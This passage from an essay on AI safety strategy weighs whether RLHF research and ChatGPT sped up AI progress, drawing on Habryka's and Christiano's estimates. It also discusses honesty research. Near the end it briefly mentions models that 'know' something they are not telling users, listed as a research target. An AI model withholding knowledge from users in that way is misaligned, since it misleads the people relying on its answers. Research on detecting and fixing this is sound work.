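Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than their arguments suggest. Habryka was counting $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion a year, or 2–5%. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have had an effect of this size, and guessed that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the money went to companies pursuing advanced AI more directly and because a race between them might have further effects. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to RLHF would be smaller. They are informal guesses,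 but among the few attempts to put numbers on the last step of the chain, from investment to faster progress.

Another objection in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF if others would have done so anyway, and were responsible for speeding up AI if nobody else would have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or better matters even if others would have done it eventually, and that any harm from faster progress has to be weighed against the benefits.

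The dilemma is weaker still for honesty research. The extra benefit and the extra acceleration are both small if developers would soon have done the work themselves, and they probably would have for the basic methods of honesty training. Leading developers already run large reinforcement learning systems, and scoring an abstention higher than a wrong answer is a minor change to the reward. RLHF, by contrast, took OpenAI years of engineering before it was ready for a product.

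But the history of RLHF is also a reason to distrust confident predictions about what developers will do. Habryka recalled Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. The same reasoning would imply that hallucination isn't limiting sales much, since developers haven't solved it yet, but they may have overlooked a profitable improvement, or tried to reduce hallucination and found it difficult.

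Christiano did not think all work on human feedback was worthwhile for safety, and listed some kinds he considered especially promising. One was training models to give more correct answers where people cannot easily judge the results. Another was work on cases where there is good reason to believe a model "knows" something it is not telling its users. Customers are unlikely to notice either kind of failure, so developers have the least commercial reason to fix them.
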